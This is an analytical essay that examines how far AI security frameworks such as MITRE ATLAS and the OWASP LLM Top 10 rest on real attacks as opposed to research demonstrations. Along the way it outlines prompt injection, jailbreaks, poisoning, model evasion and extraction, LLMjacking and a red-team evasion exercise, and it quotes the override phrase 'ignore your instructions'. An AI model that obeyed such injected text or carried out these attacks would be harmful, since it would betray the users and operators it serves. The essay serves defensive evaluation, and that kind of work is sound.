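# How far AI vulnerability taxonomies rest on observed attacks

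## What counts as evidence for a category of attack

An AI vulnerability taxonomy, which security specialists also call a framework, is a published scheme that sorts attacks on AI systems, or weaknesses in them, into named categories. Companies use these schemes to decide what to test and defend, which makes sense if the categories match what attackers do or will soon do. Some categories have good evidence of this because a real adversary has attacked a system in use (an attack "in the wild"). Others have similar-looking names but rest on experiments by researchers or hired test teams, or on little more than an expert expectation that somebody will try the attack.

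### The main frameworks

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems, arranged by tactic (the attacker's goal) and technique (the method for reaching it). MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional hacking methods. According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS is based on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations", with the demonstrations coming from red teams and security groups. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. Security analysts and AI developers use the catalogue to assess threats and plan red-team exercises. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a round of work to which sixteen companies contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.

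The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its ranking of web application flaws, publishes two lists. One, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks the risks of software built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. OWASP (2026) wrote the current edition, published in August 2026, for developers, security teams and the executives in charge of them. Two leaders of the list, Lambros and Wilson (2026), explain in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that organizations use it to choose which risks get a control, a test case or a line in an audit. The top three risks are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its task needs. The other seven, in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates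 top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are supply chain risks, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption (use so heavy that it runs up costs or overloads the service), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the designer's instructions, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for a model to look up), and careless handling of a model's output. Not all of these are attacks, since a model can produce misinformation without an attacker.

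OWASP's other list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers systems that plan and act with some independence. More than 100 experts and practitioners worked on the list, which is for people who build these systems, defend them, or decide whether to deploy them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most academic of the schemes, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is intended to give later standards a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and set out to cover the "most widely studied and currently effective attacks". However, how widely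 researchers have studied an attack is a poor guide to how many attackers use it.

The schemes also draw their category boundaries in different places, which affects counts of cases per category. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compared them in *Securing AI Systems* and found that NIST lists model poisoning (tampering with a model's parameters) under three separate identifiers, so one real case could support one NIST entry or all three. They also found that NIST has an entry for property inference (working out general facts about a model's training data), but ATLAS does not. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases; the NIST edition dates from March 2025. The inclusion lag (the time between the first public record of an attack and its appearance in a framework) therefore depends partly on publishing schedules.

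### The attacks

An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a browser, a shell (a command line) or a mailbox. Some of those tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to applications joining untrusted input to the designer's prompt. The injection is direct when the attacker types it in, and indirect when the attacker plants it in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. A jailbreak is a prompt in which a user tries to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusal to help with something harmful.

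In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of a model's training data. Evasion happens once the model is in use. The attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it, as when a malware author alters a file until a detector fails to flag it. In model extraction, an attacker works out details of a model's architecture or parameters, often just by sending it queries.

All of these are model-level attacks, which work through a model's inputs, outputs, training data or weights (its learned parameters). An intruder can also reach an AI system through an ordinary flaw in the surrounding software, such as a server that hosts a model but fails to check passwords. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Both kinds can easily end up in the same incident database, where a large number of password failures would look like evidence that attackers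 are targeting models.

People also confuse attacks on AI, where an AI system is the target, with attacks using AI, where it is the attacker's tool. A fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails is using AI, while someone who plants instructions for a company's email agent is attacking the agent. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware out of it is doing both.

### Three meanings of "grounded in real attacks"

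In announcing its new LLM list, OWASP (2026) said that the research behind it draws on thousands of real-world AI security incidents. MITRE similarly appeals to observed attacks in its description of ATLAS. Such a statement can mean that each attack has happened at least once, that it happens often, or that it does serious harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

MITRE uses the example of an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, which led to losses of more than $77 million, according to a case study submitted to ATLAS. If the account is right, at least one attack of this kind has done a great deal of damage. But the case doesn't show how many other facial recognition systems attackers have tried to fool, or how much a typical victim loses. Large losses are also more likely to be written up than small ones, so the published cases may well be worse than average.

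Attacks can also be frequent without doing harm. Automated programs constantly probe ordinary internet servers and mostly fail. Similarly, a great many people could type "ignore your instructions" into a shop's chatbot without the shop losing anything. An attack can also be severe in theory without any known cases. An expert can make a sound argument that a poisoned medical model would be disastrous without being able to name a single example. That argument may justify a defence, but it isn't evidence that the attack has happened.

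Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on the OWASP list for the third year running, even though relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking isn't evidence that the attack is common. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a measure of both how far an event threatens someone and how severe the outcome would be, and practitioners can rank a rarely recorded attack first because of the harm it could do. They may also believe that most cases go unrecorded.

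### Kinds of record

An attack in the wild can involve three separate events: the attempt, when someone tries the attack; the compromise, when it works; and the loss, when it harms the victim. Many of the records people cite to support a category document none of these events.

| Kind of record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research paper: researchers describe an attack they ran themselves | The attack works under the conditions of the experiment | Whether it works on a system in use, and whether any adversary wants to try it |
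| Red-team exercise: a team attacks a realistic system with permission | The attack can work against a whole system, beyond an isolated model | Whether a real adversary has the same access, time and motive |
| Vulnerability disclosure: someone publishes a flaw in a particular product | The product had the flaw | Whether anyone exploited it |
| Logged attempt: a server's logs show someone trying the attack | Someone tried it | Who it was, and whether it would have worked |
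| Confirmed compromise: an investigation finds that an attack on a system in use succeeded | The attack has worked in the wild at least once | How common it is and what it cost |
| Measured loss: someone puts a figure on the money, data or service lost | The attack did harm of roughly that size to that victim | How common it is, and whether the victim is typical |

A measured loss implies a compromise, and a compromise implies an attempt. The inference doesn't run the other way.

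Research papers vary widely in how much they assume an attacker knows. In what Vassilev and colleagues call a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. They concede that this is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses only the interfaces open to ordinary users, so a black-box result is better evidence that an outsider could carry out the attack, though not that one has. The wording of the literature can obscure this distinction. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", and their well-known cases include altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and stop signs that a model read as speed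 limits. Those cases come from researchers' experiments. Real-world conditions make the experiments more convincing, but don't show that an adversary has carried out such an attack.

Vulnerability disclosures are more easily mistaken for evidence of attacks, because they are numerous and look official. Many carry a CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed software vulnerability. A CVE means that a company may need to install a fix, not that anyone exploited the flaw. Lambros and Wilson checked the expert ranking behind the 2026 OWASP list against 6,639 labelled "incidents", of which 6,297, or about 95%, came from three vulnerability databases (CVE, GitHub's advisories and the Open Source Vulnerabilities database). The other 342 came from a collection of AI harms and controversies, with news summaries of topics such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfake misuse, which need not involve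 an attack on an AI system. A corpus like this is useful for finding out which flaws people report, but calling every entry a real-world incident uses the word very loosely and misleads readers who take it to mean "attack".

Logged attempts have the opposite weakness, since they show activity but not its consequences. The cleanest logs come from honeypots, which are decoy services that researchers set up to record who probes them and how. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so nearly all its traffic is suspicious, though some will come from other researchers scanning the internet.

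### ATLAS's maturity labels

MITRE has built part of this distinction into its catalogue. The September 2025 release of the ATLAS data added a field for "technique maturity", which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) give three values:

- Feasible: someone has shown the technique "to work in a research or academic setting".
- Demonstrated: the technique has proved "effective in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system".
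- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique "in a real-world incident" targeting an AI-enabled system.

These labels are an improvement on a catalogue that lists every technique without distinction, but they show only whether an attack has happened. One incident is enough for "realized", so a technique that a single group used once gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. The definition requires only that the technique was used, so on a literal reading a failed attempt would qualify. The technique also need not have caused the damage. If an intruder stole a password, took a database and tried a prompt injection along the way, the prompt injection could count as "realized" even if it played no part in the theft.

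Cunningham and Dotter say that a filter based on the labels lets users of the ATLAS website "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". The filter can help with that if users don't read "mature" as "frequent" or "costly". A bank that runs one customer chatbot might reasonably worry more about a demonstrated attack on chatbots than about a realized attack on facial recognition, which it doesn't use.

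### Why a frequency needs a denominator

Calling an attack common requires knowing its rate, which is the number of attacks in a given period divided by the number of systems that could have suffered one. Suppose 20 companies that run a certain kind of AI system each report one attack in a year. If 100 such systems are in use, the reported rate is 20%, and at that rate an owner has about a two-in-three chance of at least one attack within five years, treating the years as independent. If 100,000 are in use, the same 20 reports give a rate of 0.02% and a five-year chance of about one in a thousand.

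Underreporting also changes the calculation. If R is the number of reported attacks, p the share of attacks that get reported and N the number of exposed systems, then the number of attacks per system is R / (p × N). Suppose one attack in ten gets reported. The 20 reports then represent 200 attacks, or two per system in the small population and one for every 500 systems in the large one. The share p probably differs between categories as well, which can reverse a ranking. A category with 20 reports has had 40 attacks if half of them get reported, while a category with only 10 reports has had 200 if one in twenty does.

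The right N also depends on the attack. For indirect prompt injection, it is the number of systems that read content outsiders can write. For data poisoning, it would be something like the number of training runs that use data outsiders can alter, and for model extraction, the number of models that accept outsiders' queries. A raw count of incidents across categories mixes these very different populations.

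Lambros and Wilson's corpus can't supply these numbers. Twenty entries in it would make up 0.3% of the labelled records whether 100 systems were exposed or 100,000. Their statistical model corrects for records that the classifier put in the wrong category, but it doesn't include the number of exposed systems, which is needed to calculate a rate. A honeypot operator knows how many decoys were running and for how many days, and so can calculate the rate of attempts per decoy. It is harder to establish whether attackers treat a company's real server the way they treat a decoy.

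## MITRE ATLAS and its case studies

ATLAS can claim more strongly than the other frameworks to rest on observed attacks, because MITRE publishes case studies alongside its techniques and labels the techniques by the evidence behind them. Those records only partly support the claim. Adversaries have used many of the techniques, but there is much better evidence of ordinary hacking than of attacks on the models themselves, and several of the best-known case studies describe work by researchers.

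### From the Threat Matrix to monthly releases

MITRE and Microsoft started the catalogue in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS the following year. ATLAS launched with 13 case studies, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) release notes. MITRE had added two more by the *October 2021* (2021) notes: a backdoor attack on models in mobile apps, and an attack on neural networks that detect malware. The catalogue has since grown to nearly four times that size.

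| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| February 2026 (5.4.0) | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The first three rows come from MITRE's release notes, and the fourth from LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*. The number of techniques for May 2026 comes from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which reproduces it from MITRE's data file. The other two figures for that month come from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by CyberDefenders, a company that trains security analysts. MITRE has since published at least one more release, in July 2026.

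Sources give different figures for the size of ATLAS in 2026. MITRE now issues a release every month, so counts go out of date quickly, and it has switched from version numbers like 5.4.0 to dates. Some writers also count sub-techniques as techniques, which raises the total from 101 to about 170. Others get their numbers from third parties instead of MITRE. The web page *MITRE ATLAS* warns that its version numbers and technique counts come mainly from Vectra AI, a security vendor.

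MITRE took almost four years to go from 15 case studies to 33, and then added 24 more in eight months. Attacks on AI systems may well have increased, but this growth can't be used to estimate how fast, because MITRE also changed how it collects cases. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 20 new case studies, and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, to Secure AI, a project that MITRE set up with its industry partners in 2024. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit material and produced the first of a series of rapid reports on major incidents. A single investigation can add several techniques at once. MITRE's February 2026 study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, identified seven new ones.

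### Who carried out the attacks

The project's original *Case Studies Page*, from the Threat Matrix period, introduces its seven examples as "real world attacks on production ML systems". Only one involved people who set out to harm a system in use. In 2016, Twitter users worked together to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft had to take it down within 24 hours.

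Company teams carried out three of the other cases on their own employers' systems, two at Microsoft and one at Bosch. Outside researchers carried out the remaining three. One researcher found a way into the code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. A pair got malicious emails past a filter made by Proofpoint, an email security company. Another group trained its own version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full.

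The GPT-2 case hardly seems to be an attack on a production system. The researchers read OpenAI's public documentation, gathered similar training data and adapted another publicly available model, so nothing in the account required them to access OpenAI's systems. Reproducing a company's published work isn't a security incident in the usual sense.

The selection criteria explain much of this mix. The project aimed to cover a range of attacks, types of system, uses and "personas", which it listed as average users, security researchers, ML researchers and red teams. The list didn't include criminals or governments. Choosing for variety is a sensible way to show defenders how many things can go wrong, but it can't show which attacks are common.

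Some descriptions of the modern catalogue still use the old phrase. In a guide that opens with a Microsoft red-team exercise, CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". Of the four examples that follow, only Tay is a particular attack by hostile people. Two others come from researchers and red teams, and the fourth is a general account of prompt injection and jailbreaks. "Real attack" is defensible if it means that someone really attacked a system, but most readers will take it to mean that an adversary did. MITRE's own description of ATLAS is more accurate because it includes "realistic demonstrations" as well as observed attacks.

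MITRE marks each case study as an "incident" or an "exercise", but its release notes for 2021 and 2025 give only the total, and CyberDefenders don't break down the 57 either. MITRE could publish the two numbers separately with almost no effort, and readers would learn more from them than from the total.

### The Clearview AI case

An entry in the catalogue may have little to do with machine learning, as the Clearview case shows. Clearview kept its source code in a password-protected repository but had misconfigured it so that an outsider could register as a new user. Mossab Hussein, a security researcher, registered and found credentials, copies of the company's applications, access tokens for its Slack workspace, and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples.

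The *Case Studies Page* maps this to one technique, the use of a valid account, and adds that "No Adversarial ML techniques were used". The later steps also match entries in MITRE's July 2026 data file, *ATLAS* (2026). Finding keys in a code repository fits Unsecured Credentials, and reading the repository itself fits Data from Information Repositories. Both techniques, like Valid Accounts, have counterparts in ATT&CK. Hussein could have used the same steps against a company that did not work on AI.

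The case still deserves a place in ATLAS as a warning. A company has its priorities wrong if it spends its security budget on defending its model against exotic attacks but leaves its code open to anyone who registers. The 2020 page makes the same point and recommends limited permissions, multi-factor authentication and monitoring. But the case can't support any claim about attacks on facial recognition models, and it isn't an attack in the wild, since the intruder was a researcher who reported what he found.

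### An exercise at Microsoft

Microsoft's exercise on an internal service of Azure, its cloud platform, did include a model-level attack. To disrupt the service, the red team gathered information about the model and then took three more steps. The table pairs those three with the closest techniques in the July 2026 data.

| Step | Closest techniques | Maturity label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a valid account to find the model file and training data | Valid Accounts; AI Artifact Collection | Both realized |
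| Search offline for inputs that the model gets wrong | White-Box Optimization | Demonstrated |
| Send those inputs to the live service through an exposed interface | AI Model Inference API Access; Evade AI Model | Both realized |

Getting the model file first made the second step much easier, because the team could then test as many inputs as it liked without anyone noticing. An outsider who couldn't get an account would have had to work through the public interface or build a substitute model, and might have failed.

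Retellings can leave out this condition. CyberDefenders describe what appears to be the same exercise, but say the red team "never touched the code" and built a copy of the model just by sending it queries. That would be considerably more worrying, because anyone with access to the interface could try it. In the original account, the exercise shows what an intruder can do after getting hold of the model.

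Defenders of the catalogue can reply that an exercise on a production system reveals a real weakness, whoever runs it. I think this reply is correct but limited.

A company deciding what to fix can learn a great deal from exercises, even though they aren't evidence of hostile use. Criminals could also have accessed Clearview's storage keys, and Proofpoint's real filter let the researchers' emails through. Exercises also leave better records than most incidents, because the team knows every step it took, while a victim has to reconstruct the attacker's steps from logs.

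### An incident that hardly touches the model

For an incident with a hostile attacker, consider LLMjacking, in which attackers use stolen cloud credentials to run language models at someone else's expense. MITRE lists it as case study AML.CS0030 and cites a report by Sysdig, a cloud security company. The scheme goes roughly as follows, with the closest technique after each step:

1. The attackers log in to a victim's cloud account with stolen credentials (Valid Accounts).
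2. They run tools that check the credentials and list the AI models the account can reach (Cloud Service Discovery).
3. They send queries to those models through the normal interface (AI Model Inference API Access).
4. They resell the access to other people through a proxy service (AI Service Proxies).
5. The victim gets the bill (Financial Harm).

In the July 2026 data, Valid Accounts, AI Model Inference API Access, AI Service Proxies and Financial Harm all have the "realized" label. Under MITRE's definition, LLMjacking alone would justify all four. The attackers steal a login and sell the access it gives them. They don't poison, fool or extract anything, and the model responds just as it would to a paying customer. This is a real and probably expensive attack on a company's AI service, but it's poor evidence that attackers are exploiting weaknesses specific to machine learning.

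Tay is a better example of a model-level attack, since users changed the chatbot's behaviour through the data it learned from. Tay alone would justify MITRE's current "realized" label for Training Data Poisoning. But Tay dates from 2016, so a label based only on that case wouldn't show whether anyone has poisoned a model in the ten years since.

### How the labels are distributed

A hand count of the maturity labels in the July 2026 data file covers 119 techniques and sub-techniques, about two-thirds of the catalogue, from the first technique through Masquerading (AML.T0074). The remaining entries include most of the agent techniques that MITRE has added since September 2025, so the full catalogue could have a different mix of maturity labels. The table also separates the entries that MITRE links to a counterpart in ATT&CK.

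| Entries | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Share realized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 119 | 51 | 53 | 15 | 43% |
| 22 with an ATT&CK counterpart | 15 | 5 | 2 | 68% |
| 97 without one | 36 | 48 | 13 | 37% |

By MITRE's assessment, adversaries have used somewhat under half of these techniques, and the share is much higher for conventional hacking methods than for the rest. The ATT&CK link separates these two groups only roughly. AI Service Proxies has a link although it concerns AI, and Reverse Shell, a standard way to control a hacked computer, has none. The 36 "realized" entries without a link also include Consumer Hardware, which means only that an attacker acquired ordinary equipment, and several types of harm, which aren't methods of attack. The share of distinctively AI-related methods that adversaries have used could therefore be lower than 37%.

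Sub-techniques also tend to have weaker labels than top-level techniques. About half of the top-level techniques in the count are "realized" (31 of 61), but only about a third of the sub-techniques are (20 of 58). No technique in the count has a weaker label than any of its own sub-techniques, so one "realized" sub-technique is enough for the whole technique to be labelled "realized". For example, Manipulate AI Model is "realized", but Embed Malware (hiding malicious code in a model file) is the only one of its four sub-techniques with that label. Tampering with a model's weights, its architecture or the templates that build its prompts is only "demonstrated". Someone who reads only the top-level label could easily conclude that criminals are altering models' weights.

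The pattern is similar for Craft Adversarial Data, the technique of altering an input so that a model gets it wrong. The three sub-techniques that use optimization algorithms are all "demonstrated", as is the use of a backdoor trigger. Only Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes the input by hand until something works, is "realized". We would expect this if attackers prefer the easiest method that works. For prompt injection, too, the parent technique and the direct form are "realized", while the indirect form is only "demonstrated".

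Some labels look too low. MITRE added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in April 2026 and labelled it "feasible", which should mean it has worked in research. But the entry describes large criminal campaigns and cites ten records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, including one about a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may count only its own case studies when it sets a label, or it may not have updated this one. There are also smaller inconsistencies. For example, Extract LLM System Prompt is "feasible", while a nearly identical entry for discovering a system prompt is "demonstrated".

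The filter that MITRE added in 2026 helps readers separate hostile use from research. A "realized" label is decent evidence that an adversary has used some form of the technique, but a "feasible" label is weak evidence that none has. The filter sorts techniques, not case studies, so readers who want to see the evidence for a "realized" label have to look through the examples on the technique's page.

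### Who submits the cases

Outsiders can propose techniques and case studies to ATLAS. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the website checks uploaded case studies against a schema, which defines the fields a file must contain and their format. This check can catch a missing field, but it can't establish that an attack happened. MITRE's staff presumably make that judgement, but the release notes don't describe what proof the staff ask for.

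Exercises are probably overrepresented in the catalogue relative to hostile attacks, though nobody knows by how much. A researcher who breaks into a system gains a publication and some reputation from describing it, while a company that suffers a break-in often has good reasons to keep quiet. (MITRE runs a separate scheme, AI Incident Sharing, for companies that want to report in confidence.) The incidents in the catalogue are likely to be those that were too public to hide, such as Tay, or large enough to attract investigators, such as the tax-authority fraud.

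Security vendors have a further motive, because a company that sells protection against an attack benefits when a respected framework lists that attack. MITRE worked with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, on the September 2025 release, which added 15 techniques and sub-techniques but only one case study. The new entries included planting false information in an agent's memory and stealing credentials from its configuration. Zenity may well have been right about all of them, and a framework that waited for victims would give defenders little warning. But the release shows that ATLAS can add techniques much faster than case studies.

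Excluding vendor reports would make the catalogue worse, because vendors are often the first to see an attack. The LLMjacking case study came from Sysdig's research. For its "realized" entry on compromised agent tools, MITRE cites the security firm Koi, which reported a malicious MCP server that stole users' emails. Reports like these are some of the best evidence of hostile activity that ATLAS has, but they come from companies with something to sell. Readers can reasonably give them more weight when the victim, the software's maintainer or a rival firm has confirmed them. The number of case studies behind a technique deserves much less weight, because five write-ups may only mean that five research teams found the same attack interesting.

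## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications checked against incident records

ATLAS adds write-ups one at a time. For the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP instead compared its experts' ranking with one based on counts from thousands of database records. Lambros and Wilson published the comparison in August 2026 and found that the two rankings barely agree. They are unusually open about their study's weaknesses, but it can't show which ranking is closer to what attackers do, because most of the records describe software flaws, and language models of doubtful accuracy sorted them.

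### How OWASP compiled the list

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. Project founder Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to affect the decisions.

The working group started with 20 candidate risks. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the group folded into broader entries. About 29 practitioners scored each candidate for importance. Their median rankings produced one ordering, and the incident records produced another. The final list gives the practitioners' ordering a weight of 0.75 and the records' ordering 0.25. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads defended this split by calling the list "a consensus product" that one noisy year of data shouldn't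 overturn.

A simple version of the blend takes a weighted average of the two ranks. Prompt injection ranked 1st with the experts and 12th in the records, so it scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and a lower score means a higher rank. Misinformation ranked 13th with the experts and 2nd in the records, so it scores 10.25. Lambros and Wilson mainly use a more elaborate version, which puts the expert ranks and the estimated incident rates on a common scale. They repeat the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values to get a range of positions for each risk.

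The same arithmetic gives 7 for persistent memory poisoning (planting false information that an agent keeps between sessions) and 9.25 for the exploitation of MCP tools. Both scores are higher than misinformation's, but of the three, only misinformation is on the published list. The working group had excluded all six new candidates, with some reason, since OWASP's separate agentic list covers models that have tools and memory. As a result, the incident records could change only the order of the ten existing entries.

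The incident records influenced only some of the ten positions. For data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption, Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate what share of the true cases their corpus had caught, so the vote alone decided those positions. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth on that vote.

Some of the published ranks are also more precise than the analysis supports. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure are almost certainly both in the top three, but which comes first depends on the version of the blend, and the simple version puts sensitive information disclosure ahead. The calculation also can't reliably order misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling, which the published list ranks seventh to tenth.

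The expert ranking carries three-quarters of the weight, and the survey behind it had about 29 respondents. Descriptions of the list can suggest a larger vote. OWASP credits the list to "hundreds of AI security experts", and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, contrasts one year of data with the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Hundreds of people may well have drafted and reviewed the document.

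### Sorting the records

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Of those, 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of news summaries about AI harms. The rest came from the CVE, GitHub and Open Source Vulnerabilities databases, which they searched for AI-related keywords. This search also brought in software that mentions machine learning but contains no language model.

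Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 candidate risks, or to none. A label counted as more reliable when all three models chose it than when they split.

The authors verified 323 labels by hand to help measure precision, the share of the records under a label that belong there. One reviewer also worked through 1,200 records to build an answer key. The key served mainly to measure recall, the share of the records belonging under a label that the classifier found.

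Precision was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain risks, but 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. About seven in eight records under that last label therefore belonged elsewhere. All 323 hand checks used records from the vulnerability databases, so precision on the AIAAIC records is unknown.

The answer key also has problems. The reviewer, whom the paper identifies as the project's author, labelled each record from its text before seeing the three models' votes, then made a final decision. The first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. The final label differed on 553 of the 1,200 records, or 46%. If the 75% applies to the whole set, the reviewer initially disagreed with the models about 900 times and switched to their answer in at least 347 of those cases. Some of these changes were surely right, because the categories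 are confusing and a second opinion helps. But the blind first step was meant to keep the models' mistakes out of the answer key, and a reviewer who switches this often may have let many in.

A small outside check was not encouraging either. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative supplied 46 incidents that it had curated separately, and the paper's classification matched 26% of the existing labels, or about 12 of the 46. The paper calls this modest corroboration. With 20 categories, 26% is probably better than guessing, but the method disagreed with the curators on about three incidents in four and needs more work before anyone relies on its counts.

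### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Raw counts would mislead when some labels are so unreliable, so Lambros and Wilson use a statistical model that adjusts each count for precision and recall and carries the uncertainty through to the final rank. The core of any such correction is a short formula:

true cases = labels × precision / recall

If the classifier labels 100 records as vector and embedding weaknesses, 13% precision means that only 13 of those labels are correct. If it also finds only half of the true cases (a figure assumed for illustration), the corpus contains about 26, roughly a quarter of the number labelled.

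| Labels | Precision | Recall (assumed) | Implied true cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 186 |
| 100 | 13% | 50% | 26 |
| 100 | 13% | 13% | 100 |
| 100 | 13% | 1% | 1,300 |

The paper says that low-precision entries "get large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise, but removing noise makes a count smaller. Low recall pushes an estimate up, and the overall correction is upward only when recall is lower than precision. The paper gets this right elsewhere, where it says that a category with 30% precision "looks busy" because most of its records belong to other categories. The mistake may be confined to the explanation, and the model itself may be correct, but a reader who relied on the explanation would misjudge which categories the correction favours.

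The last row of the table is a more serious worry. For 16 of the 20 entries, the authors had no direct measurement of recall on the AIAAIC records and assumed it was about 1%, meaning that the classifier missed about 99 cases for each one it found. They call this assumption conservative. They also had no measure of precision for these records, and used a starting assumption that averages 50%. Under the simple formula, each labelled record then stands for 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 true cases, while a prompt injection record from a vulnerability database, at 93% precision and an assumed 50% recall, stands for about two.

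The full model is more complicated than this and gives wide ranges where there is little information. Still, if misinformation is one of the 16 entries, its second place among the incidents could depend heavily on a number that nobody measured.

### How far the two rankings agree

Lambros and Wilson compare the rankings using weighted kappa, which measures how far two orderings agree beyond chance and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from -0.16 to 0.57.

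So the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to moderate agreement. The interval is wide partly because the comparison covers only the 17 measurable entries, and partly because most of the incident ranks are very uncertain. The five largest disagreements were as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
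| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse (using a model to do harm) | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

For each of these risks, the estimated probability that the two rankings put it in different thirds of the list is more than 83%. However, the intervals overlap for all of them except prompt injection and misinformation. Memory poisoning and MCP tools could have an incident rank anywhere from 6 to 20, a range too wide to be very informative.

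After correction, the interval for prompt injection's rank runs from 4 to 18, so it could well belong in the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine reports OWASP's widely repeated statement that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten on raw incidents alone. That holds for the raw count and for the middle estimate after correction, but the width of the interval makes the claim look too firm.

### Why prompt injection ranks low in the records

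OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a "defense effect". It argues that companies work hard to block prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Lambros and Wilson give much the same explanation.

Others have restated the claim more strongly. Invicti says that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working". Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a penetration-testing firm, says that exploitation of prompt injection in production is "getting increasingly rare". The study doesn't report a trend over time, and its corpus couldn't show one in exploitation because it consists mostly of disclosed flaws.

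Defences also wouldn't have much effect on a corpus like this. When a company filters hostile text out of its chatbot, researchers can still report flaws in other companies' products. Heavy interest in a type of flaw might even increase the number of disclosures, because more people look for it. Defences could reduce the number of news stories about successful attacks, but news stories make up only 5% of the records.

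People in the project doubt that the defences hold. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called the attack an "unresolved problem" in June. The 2026 list advises companies to assume that attackers will manage to manipulate the model. Limiting what a manipulated model can do is a sensible defence, and some companies may have done it well enough that successful injections caused no damage. OWASP could offer this as an explanation for the low count, but confirming it would require records of successful injections that did no damage, which these databases don't keep.

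Penetration tests provide some evidence independent of CVEs. Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, a press release about its tests during 2025, lists prompt injection among the ten most common critical and high-severity findings on companies' internal systems. Edgescan sells such tests, and the release doesn't give the number of systems containing a language model. But if strong defences were the reason public databases hold so few cases, testers shouldn't be finding the flaw this often.

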